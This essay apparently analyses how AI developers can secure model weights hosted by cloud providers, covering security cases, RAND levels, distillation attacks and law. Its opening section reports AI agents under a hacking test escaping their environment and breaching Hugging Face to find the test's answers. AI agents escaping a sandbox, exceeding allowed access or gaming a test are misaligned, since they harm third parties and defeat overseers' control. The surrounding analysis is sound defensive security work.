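
In July 2026, AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into the hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models and had reduced their tendency to refuse such work. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* describes how the models escaped the test environment and broke into the company to look for the test's answers. They used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, and they reached its production database.

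The attack lasted from July 11 to 13. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later found that about 700 agents took part. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. In response, OpenAI tightened its controls on such tests and gave Hugging Face access to its models for defensive work.

Much of the cost of attacking a hosting company has been paying the few people who can find unknown flaws and combine them. Here the agents did that work in days, without anyone asking them to attack Hugging Face. The attack may still have been expensive, because it used a lot of computing power and an unreleased OpenAI model. Others will probably be able to run similar models before long, and the cost per attempt should then fall. Cheaper attacks would mainly help outsiders, since a provider's management doesn't need to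 hack its own servers.

Hugging Face said the breach had exposed internal datasets and users' credentials. ITPro doesn't report that the agents copied any private weights, but the disclosure doesn't rule that out, because some users keep private models on the site and a stolen credential might give access to them.

### Contractors with access to Mythos

In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that the key worked for several models and gave the contractors about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says that the route stayed open for several weeks in total and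 that Anthropic learned about it from an outside tip.

Fortune (2026) reported in April that a group was using Mythos Preview without permission, and Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a claim about access through a vendor. This may be the same incident, but the accounts don't establish that.

The contractors most resemble colluding insiders, although they worked for a supplier that didn't host the weights. Anthropic said they accessed no weights or customer data, and it hasn't publicly described any penalty for them. It was able to cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it because the model was still running on servers Anthropic controlled. But Anthropic found out two weeks later, which would have been too late if the contractors had copied the weights.

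### Copying a model through its outputs

Someone who wants a model's abilities may not need its weights, because they can train another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) of secretly doing this to Claude. According to Anthropic, they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges, more than 13 million of them by MiniMax. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from IP addresses and details of the requests, but it hasn't released the underlying data.

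That is about 670 exchanges per account. Assuming each exchange produced 1,000 tokens of output at $15 per million tokens, all 16 million would cost $240,000. The real bill could be several times higher, since coding tasks often produce long outputs, and the companies also had to pay to train their own models. The bill would still be tiny compared with the $78 million that RAND cites for training GPT-4. Breaking a website's terms of service is also much less likely to lead to prison than stealing weights from a data centre.

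Distillation can also keep up with new releases, whereas someone who stole one model's weights would have to steal again to get the next model's. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Stolen weights would still be worth more to some attackers than a distilled model. A distilled model learns mainly the skills its makers chose to ask about, and its own capacity limits how well it learns them. A thief gets every ability the original has, can study its internal workings, and can take a model that nobody outside the developer has used. The thief can also run the model without the developer monitoring its use or closing the account.

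Distillation therefore replaces theft better for some attackers than for others. It probably suits a rival company that mostly wants to improve its own coding model. A state that wants to use the best model in secret gets less from it, and an insider who wants to make the model public gets almost nothing. Criminals may need neither distillation nor stolen weights, because they can buy stolen accounts. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, says that Google's security researchers found access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on sale at discounts of up to 97%.

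In a managed service, the model's outputs pass through the hosting provider's machines, so a dishonest management could try to collect them without opening fake accounts. Amazon's limits on its Bedrock operators wouldn't prevent this, because management could change them. Collecting outputs this way would betray every customer of the service as well as the developer, which is a reason to think a provider would find it riskier than a foreign competitor does.

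Anthropic has begun to make distillation harder. According to rud.is, it shows users summaries of Claude's reasoning and has a smaller model shorten much of the text Claude writes between steps of a task. In Anthropic's tests, models trained on the altered transcripts improved clearly less at coding and hacking than models trained on the originals, while the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against people who try to get around them.

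It also counts about 10,000 transcripts as enough for a successful attack if they produce a real improvement. If a transcript is roughly one exchange, 15 accounts could collect that many at the average rate in the 2026 campaigns. Closing fraudulent accounts therefore won't stop distillation unless Anthropic finds nearly all of them.

Better defences against distillation would make theft more attractive to anyone who could do either. For illustration, suppose a rival values a full copy of the model at $1 billion and can get 60% of that value through distillation. Stealing the weights would then be worth an extra $400 million. If better defences cut the share available through distillation to 20%, theft would be worth an extra $800 million. Anthropic's August report lists stricter customer checks and the company's distillation defences among the changes that make stealing weights comparatively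 more attractive.

Developers should still make distillation harder, since most companies that can open fake accounts can't get into a guarded data centre. But they should strengthen their weight security at the same time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company judged in April that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic has since reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Both changes should help against hackers and Anthropic's own insiders, but much less against a provider.

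### What silence proves

Thefts often stay hidden until the thief does something visible or someone else speaks up.

| Event | Time before discovery | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral leak | Days | The leaker published the file |
| Ding's uploads | 19 months | A tip about his public pitch |
| Microsoft email intrusion | About a month | A customer checked its own logs |
| Theft of Microsoft's key | Unknown | The hackers used it |
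| Hugging Face breach | Five days at most before disclosure | Hugging Face announced it |
| Contractors' access to Mythos | About two weeks | An outside tip |

A provider's management could steal weights without being discovered in most of these ways. It would have no reason to publish the weights, and it controls the logs that a suspicious developer would want to see. Copying the weights wouldn't interrupt the developer's service either, because the original file stays in place. Someone in the company might still reveal the theft, particularly if the company used the weights to build a product.

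Suppose there is a 10% chance that a provider has stolen a developer's weights. If 80% of such thefts became public, the lack of any report would lower that chance to 2.2%, but if only 10% became public, it would lower it only to 9.1%. Ding's case suggests that the share that becomes public could be low, since even a single engineer who boasted about his work went undetected for 19 months, although Google had a strong interest in catching him.

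The record is also short. Three providers hosting a model for four years give 12 provider-years of evidence. If every theft became public and each provider had a 22% chance of stealing the weights each year, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no thefts. If only one theft in ten became public, all three providers could steal the weights every year and there would still be a 28% chance of no report.

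A lack of reported thefts is much better evidence about people who steal weights to publish them. Publishing reveals the theft, so if many insiders at providers had both the motive and the access, leading proprietary models would probably have appeared online by now. This is mildly reassuring about activists and people with grudges, but not about a company or state that wants to keep its copy private.

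A stolen model may be hard to identify by its behaviour, because distillation can also make one model resemble another. If a competitor's new model suddenly wrote like Claude and made the same odd mistakes, Anthropic would have reason to be suspicious. But Anthropic says that companies have already distilled Claude on a large scale, so a provider that had trained its own model with stolen weights could blame the similarity on Claude's outputs, which are now all over the internet.

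## What a developer would have to show

A provider could steal weights without leaving any public trace, so the absence of known thefts doesn't show that hosted weights are safe. A developer needs positive evidence, which it can organise as a security case. The format comes from safety engineering, where operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms write safety cases to persuade regulators that their facilities are acceptably safe.

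A security case starts with a claim, such as "a technician who removes a drive from a server can't read the weights on it". The developer then states its assumptions, such as that the technician has no help from the people who manage the keys. It divides the claim into sub-claims that it can check separately: drives hold the weights only in encrypted form, and no drive holds the key. It gives evidence for each sub-claim, which might be a test where an outsider picks 50 drives and tries to read them. Finally, it lists the remaining doubts. For example, a server that crashes may save a copy of its memory to a drive, and a test on drives from healthy servers wouldn't reveal that.

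If any sub-claim is false, the whole claim may fail. If six independent sub-claims are each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all six are true is only 74%. RAND similarly argues that spending more to keep out hackers doesn't make up for weak protection against intruders, and that one badly guarded extra copy of the weights can undo an otherwise comprehensive system.

A developer can compensate for doubtful sub-claims by adding independent layers of defence. RAND defines these as layers that would each stay secure even if all the others failed, and it calls for two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer had a 20% chance of failing, two would both fail 4% of the time and four would all fail 0.16%. But these figures hold only if nothing can disable several layers at once. A provider's management controls the locked doors, the access logs and the hypervisor, so against management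 these count as roughly one layer.

### Three claims of increasing strength

A developer could try to defend any of these claims about weights on a provider's machines (the figures are illustrative):

1. The insider claim: one employee of the provider, with the access their job gives them, has less than a 1% chance of taking a usable copy within a year.
2. The management claim: the provider's management, which can give its staff any order and change anything in its buildings, has less than a 5% chance of getting a usable copy within a year, even if it spends $100 million.
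3. The state claim: a government that can compel or infiltrate the provider has less than a 10% chance within a year, even if it spends $1 billion.

The $1 billion figure comes from Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard for SL5, which assumes operations of that size, comparable to the work of 1,000 experts over several years.

The claims differ most in what the developer may assume. For the insider claim, the developer can assume that the provider's management is honest and that its security team will act on an alarm. For the management claim, it has to drop both assumptions, but it can still assume that Intel, AMD or NVIDIA won't help the provider forge an attestation. For the state claim, it may have to drop that assumption too, because a government might compel the chip maker as well as the provider. If the same government can also compel the developer, no arrangement with the provider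 will protect the weights.

| Sub-claim | Evidence for the insider claim | Evidence for the management claim | Evidence for the state claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of every copy | Surprise checks that match the developer's inventory | The developer's own record of every key release, tied to machines it has inspected | The same at very few sites, with searches for hidden equipment |
| Control of keys | No employee of the provider can release a key alone | Keys stay outside the provider, and the provider can't forge the attestation that releases them | Several people in different countries must agree to a release |
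| Software integrity | Two-person review and signed software | The developer approves every version, including firmware, and can rebuild it from source | The same, with independent checks of the chip's design and root keys |
| Physical tampering | Failed attempts by a tester with a technician's access | Failed attempts by a skilled team with full control of the building | Failed attempts by a team with experience of intelligence services |
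| Detection | Alarms reach people the insider can't influence | Alarms reach the developer directly, and the provider can't alter them | The same, with help from a counterintelligence agency |
| Response | The provider suspends the employee's access within hours | The developer can stop key releases and inspect servers without the provider's consent | The hardware erases the weights before soldiers can reach them |

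A reasonable sceptic could accept the claim about insiders on evidence a good provider could produce today. It may be impossible to convince everyone of the claim about states. Some experts RAND interviewed thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

A developer would probably also need a government's help to defend the state claim. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough without it, and IFP, a US think tank, has published a proposal by researchers behind the RAND report for a national sprint towards SL5. This help would be useful against a foreign state but would do little against the developer's own government, which is often the one best placed to compel the provider.

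### How much of the management claim has public support

Habryka's accusation concerns the management claim. Anthropic has published more about its weight security than it had to, so Claude is a fair model to test the claim on. In the table below, "publicly supported" means an independent party has published a favourable assessment of the point. "Asserted" means a company has stated the point without evidence outsiders can check, and "unaddressed" means the companies' public accounts do not settle it.

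| Sub-claim | What is public about Claude | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic knows where every copy is | Anthropic says it limits where weights may be stored, using the cloud platform's own tools | Asserted |
| The provider can't use the decryption key | Anthropic co-wrote a paper comparing three places to keep the key, but hasn't said which it uses | Unaddressed |
| The provider's existing commands can't read the weights | NCC Group's 2023 review supported this for the design of AWS's Nitro servers | Publicly supported, for AWS's design only |
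| Only approved software loads the weights | Anthropic says partners must check software integrity, and AWS says it signs its inference software | Asserted |
| Management can't approve altered software | AWS signs its own updates and doesn't say that developers approve them | Unaddressed |
| Opening a server doesn't expose the weights | AWS and Google claim some physical protection, without publishing tests | Asserted for AWS and Google, unaddressed for Azure |
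| Anthropic would notice an attempt | AWS doesn't let developers see Bedrock's logs | Unaddressed |
| Anthropic could stop a theft under way | Anthropic has described cutting off stolen access to a model, but not a hostile host | Unaddressed |

Only one of the eight sub-claims has public support. That support concerns the commands available to AWS staff in 2023, and management could change those commands. The physical sub-claim is weaker than the word "asserted" suggests, because published experiments have broken the memory protection on Intel and AMD processors.

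These marks are based on the public record, and the actual defences could deserve higher ones. Anthropic left an appendix out of its public Risk Report, and its contracts with providers are private. But the public record alone gives no good reason to believe the management claim.

Anthropic should settle who controls the keys before it addresses the other missing evidence. The provider already stores the encrypted file, so physical protection hardly matters if the provider can also use the key. If Anthropic held the keys and approved every version of the software, the provider would need to attack the hardware or exploit a flaw in the approved software to get the weights. Key control is also one of the cheaper gaps to close.

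### What outside standards require

RAND's benchmarks apply to deployed weights. They cover five settings, including models that the public uses through an API and models that a separate organisation runs on its own premises. RAND offers them as guidance and doesn't certify anyone, so a developer may reach the same level by other means.

Even SL3 is hard to meet with ordinary cloud hosting. RAND says a developer that stores weights in the cloud should use a network reserved for sensitive data, such as AWS's government cloud rather than standard AWS. The machines that store the weights shouldn't be shared with other organisations. The developer or a high-end security firm, not the building's owner, should guard the premises. RAND also specifies that "no third-party service has access to the weights".

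Taken literally, that last requirement rules out a managed service like Bedrock, where AWS's own software loads the model. SL3 is the level meant to protect against insiders and industrial espionage, so a developer that sells its model this way would have to explain what it does instead before claiming SL3. RAND would also let only 20 people copy the weights, whereas Habryka thought the broad reading of Anthropic's policy excluded thousands of people.

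RAND suspected that standard cloud service would be inadequate for SL4, though "a more boutique service" might work. The developer's hardware needs at least its own room, and guards and digital systems must stop any one or two people from reaching it without further approval. RAND also wants confidential computing that resists physical attack, which GPUs didn't offer when RAND published its report in 2024. The chip makers' exclusions suggest that GPUs still don't offer it.

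At SL4, RAND also wants hardware to limit the total data leaving the protected area each year to a small share of the weights' size, such as 5%. For a 1-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or roughly 400 tokens of plain text per second. A busy group of servers could exceed that just by answering customers. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about whether such limits are practical.

At SL4, RAND says employees should know how to report illegitimate access to someone outside the company, such as the FBI, if a senior official is involved. This comes close to dealing with an executive who orders a theft. RAND wrote it for the developer's own employees, so to use it against a provider, the developer would have to get the same instructions to the provider's technicians, perhaps through the contract.

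At SL5, RAND wants weights kept on a completely isolated network, except when they are in production use. It said that developers needed more research before they could serve models to the public at this level. Thiergart and colleagues mostly avoid the problem in their March 2026 draft, because they design their isolated network for developing and training a model and using it internally. They expect the value of the most capable models to come increasingly from automating research inside the company.

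Their draft still contains useful requirements for a rented site. Each group of machines with direct access to the weights must be in a single building. Two specially vetted people must be present at all times, and one of them must escort any vendor. The accelerators must protect the weights even if an attacker controls the host or physically attacks the chip. Thiergart and colleagues say current chips don't meet this requirement, partly because NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs rely on a trusted execution environment on the main processor to isolate their memory.

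They also describe how someone might get the weights out by combining several programs that the developer has individually approved, which ordinary code review could miss. One remedy they suggest is to run only larger, fixed programs that reviewers have shown can't leak data, alone or in combination. Another is a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC, in which the accelerator checks the order of its tasks and doesn't have to trust the main processor.

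Under the draft, a chief security officer or site security manager can accredit a facility. At a rented site, a sceptic would ask which company employs that person. If the provider does, managers who wanted to steal the weights could also order that person to accredit the site.

Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter requires a company to state which attackers it intends to withstand, including at least insiders, as well as outsiders who lack state backing. The duty to secure a model's weights lasts until the company publishes or securely deletes them. The chapter therefore covers a model like Claude, which customers can use but can't download, even though the detailed measures refer to "unreleased" weights.

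Several of the chapter's measures match the sub-claims of a security case. The developer must keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights, and should use confidential computing where feasible. It must also report a serious security breach, including theft of the weights, within five days of learning of it. However, a developer could comply without naming its hosting companies as possible thieves. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a hypothetical developer might turn the chapter into its own policy.

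California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised transfer by "internal or external parties". A provider is presumably an external party, so a developer would struggle to argue that this requirement doesn't cover theft by a provider. But the law sets no minimum level of protection. "Unreleased" is also ambiguous, since it could mean weights that nobody can download or only those of models that aren't yet on sale.

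SB 53 requires companies to report weight theft only if it causes death or injury. A developer that discovered a provider secretly using its stolen model to improve the provider's own products would probably not have to report it. Anthropic says its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, is its compliance document for SB 53 and covers how it protects weights.

| Standard | Does it cover deployed weights? | Does it name providers as a threat? |
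|---|---|---|
| RAND's SL3 and SL4 | Yes | As suppliers and third parties, who shouldn't have access |
| RAND's SL5 | Yes, but serving models to the public needs more research | As suppliers and third parties |
| Draft SL5 standard | Internal use only | It lists insiders, suppliers and intruders, without singling out the host |
| EU Code | Yes, until the developer publishes or deletes the weights | No, though a developer may add them |
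| SB 53 | Probably | Only as "external parties" |

A developer could therefore satisfy the two legal instruments with a document that never discusses theft by a provider. RAND's benchmarks are much more demanding, but they are voluntary.

### The secrecy objection

A developer may object that publishing a security case would help thieves. RAND accepts that companies can't responsibly disclose everything about their defences, and at SL4 it wants them to treat significant parts of the weight-security system as secret. But it warns that one security team's idiosyncratic view could have consequences far beyond its own company, which is a reason to let others check that view.

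Secrecy helps much less against a provider than against an outside hacker, because the provider knows its own building, firmware and staff rotas. But it may not know how the developer watches for theft. RAND suggests, for instance, placing a fake copy of the weights on a server and raising an alarm if anyone opens it. The trap stops working once a thief knows which copy is fake, so the developer has good reason to keep that secret.

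A developer can still state its security claim without revealing any of its alarms. It can say who holds the keys, which attacks it excluded, and that it has tried to withstand the provider's management. Cryptographers have long held that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A developer shouldn't rely on a defence that fails as soon as the provider, which installed the servers, learns that it exists.

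A potential thief learns something from an admission that management is out of scope. But Habryka reached much the same conclusion from public information, and a provider's engineers could do so more easily.

### Ways to check a secret defence

A developer could give a vetted outside reviewer the full case and publish only the reviewer's verdict on each claim. The reviewer could then see material redacted from the public version and compare the developer's account with the provider's. The reviewer needs access to both companies, because an honest developer can be wrong about what happens at the provider's facilities. Who hires the reviewer also matters, because a provider that chose and paid for the review could limit its scope.

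Anthropic has reported part of this arrangement. Its July 2026 transparency page says that independent assessors evaluate its cybersecurity and that its Risk Reports are subject to outside review. The page doesn't say that any reviewer has inspected a provider's data centre.

Physical tests there would give much stronger evidence. RAND says a serious test team needs substantial funding, access to the design and code, and an employee's credentials so that it can imitate an insider. At SL4, RAND also wants testers to start from the server that holds the weights and look for ways to get information out. Testing the management claim would require the provider to give the team everything that management could order, including help from its engineers. The developer could put a dummy model on the servers so that a successful attack wouldn't leak anything valuable.

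The developer should choose the server and the date and give the provider little warning, because a provider that knows about a test months ahead can secure one rack especially well for it. Even then, tests alone can't easily show that an attack is unlikely to succeed. If ten independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. Getting that limit below 5% takes 59 attempts, all of them failures. The developer therefore also needs a convincing explanation of why the attacks fail. Anthropic has said that partners must carry out penetration testing, but it hasn't described a test in which a team with management's powers opened a running server.

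A developer could also publish the scope of a test and keep the findings private. Readers would learn which attackers the team imitated, what access it had, how long it worked and whether the developer fixed what the team found. NCC Group's report on Nitro, for example, lists physical attacks as out of scope, so readers can tell that nobody should cite it as evidence about them. Anthropic shares some audit documents through its Trust Center, but it hasn't published the scope of a test against its hosts.

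Finally, a developer could write audit rights into its contract with the provider, such as the right to visit at short notice, remove a server for inspection, receive logs directly and learn about firmware changes before the provider installs them. Anthropic says that vendors hosting its data or infrastructure must maintain a documented security programme, undergo independent audits and hold recognised certifications. These requirements don't necessarily give Anthropic the right to choose the auditor or open a rack.

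Audit rights are cheap compared with new hardware, and they probably deter careless or junior staff. But the provider controls what the auditor sees between visits. Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that outsiders may struggle to verify a provider's limits on operator access. The best support for the management claim would be physical tests by a reviewer the developer chooses, with a published scope and a contractual right to repeat them.

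### Partial measures

A developer that can't yet defend the management claim can still reduce its exposure.

| Measure | Main cost | Whom it hinders | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer providers | Less computing power and a weaker bargaining position | Everyone at the provider it drops | Everyone at the remaining providers |
| Keys held outside the provider | Engineering work, and servers that can't restart if the key service fails | Outsiders and insiders who copy stored files | Anyone who can read a running server or forge its attestation |
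| Only weaker models on less secure sites | Lost sales at those sites | Nobody, but they have less to steal | Theft of the weaker models |
| Tamper-evident racks | Slower repairs and regular inspections | Lone technicians | Management, unless the alarms go straight to the developer |
| A statement that providers are trusted | Some embarrassment | Nobody | Every attack by a provider |

With three providers at the illustrative 2% a year each, dropping one lowers the combined chance from 5.9% to 4%. Dropping an unusually risky provider would help more.

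Dropping a provider can also shorten the security case. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* (elsiejang1) reports that Anthropic uses NVIDIA's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's own chips, which have different security designs. Anthropic therefore needs a separate argument about physical tampering for each. However, a developer short of computing power may then have to turn customers away.

Keeping the keys outside the provider is probably the best value. It won't stop a determined management team, but the team would have to attack a running machine or an attestation, which takes more people and leaves more chances for someone to object.

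Restricting less secure sites to weaker models limits the damage from a theft but doesn't make theft harder. Anthropic already keeps its Fable and Mythos models out of the Azure-hosted version of Foundry, though possibly for other reasons. The measure works best when the gap in capability between the models is large. If the weaker model is only a few months behind, a rival may still gain a lot from stealing it.

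Tamper-evident racks have seals or sensors that show whether someone has opened them. They suit the insider claim because a technician can't easily explain a broken seal, but a provider's management can replace the seal or call the opening routine maintenance. An alarm that the developer owns would be harder to dismiss, as long as the developer also controls its power and network connection.

### Should a developer simply trust its providers?

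The easiest measure is for the developer to say openly that it trusts Amazon, Google or Microsoft not to order a theft. There is a good case for that trust at present. Executives who ordered a theft would risk prison, and a copy of Claude held by Google wouldn't obviously help the terrorists and small groups that worried Karnofsky most.

Trusting the provider also lets a developer spend more on defending against likelier attackers. Suppose it could use its budget either to cut the yearly chance of theft by outsiders from 10% to 5%, or to cut the chance of provider-directed theft from 2% to 0.5%. The first option reduces the risk by more than three times as much. RAND likewise recommends that companies generally make their defences at one level work well before investing in the next. Even Habryka could accept this choice if Anthropic admitted making it.

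One reason not to trust a provider is that a theft by its management could lead to a second theft. Managers who steal weights have to hide them from most of their own security staff, so the secret copy may be less well protected than the original. A foreign state or a criminal group could then steal that copy from the provider. The developer wouldn't know the copy existed, so it couldn't warn anyone.

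The capability argument is also weaker than it was in 2025. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, for defensive security work, and anyone with the stolen weights could ignore such limits. Providers will also have more incentive to steal weights if models start to automate AI research. Thiergart and colleagues report that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028 and that Anthropic's chief executive has suggested models might build their successors within one or two years.

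Thiergart and colleagues warn that chip makers need years to develop security features and must include them before they finalise a design. A developer that waits to pay for this work until it no longer trusts its providers may have to choose between leaving its best model exposed and withdrawing it from their data centres. A developer can therefore trust its providers today and still have reason to pay now for hardware that would make that trust unnecessary.

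An explicit statement of trust is reasonable as a temporary measure if it is narrow. It should name the companies and cover only decisions by their management, so that the developer still has to defend the insider claim and protect the weights from outsiders who break in. It should also say which new capability would end the trust, since a provider's temptation grows with the value of the model. Anthropic's exclusion of "sophisticated insiders" is not narrow in this way and does not say which capability would end it.
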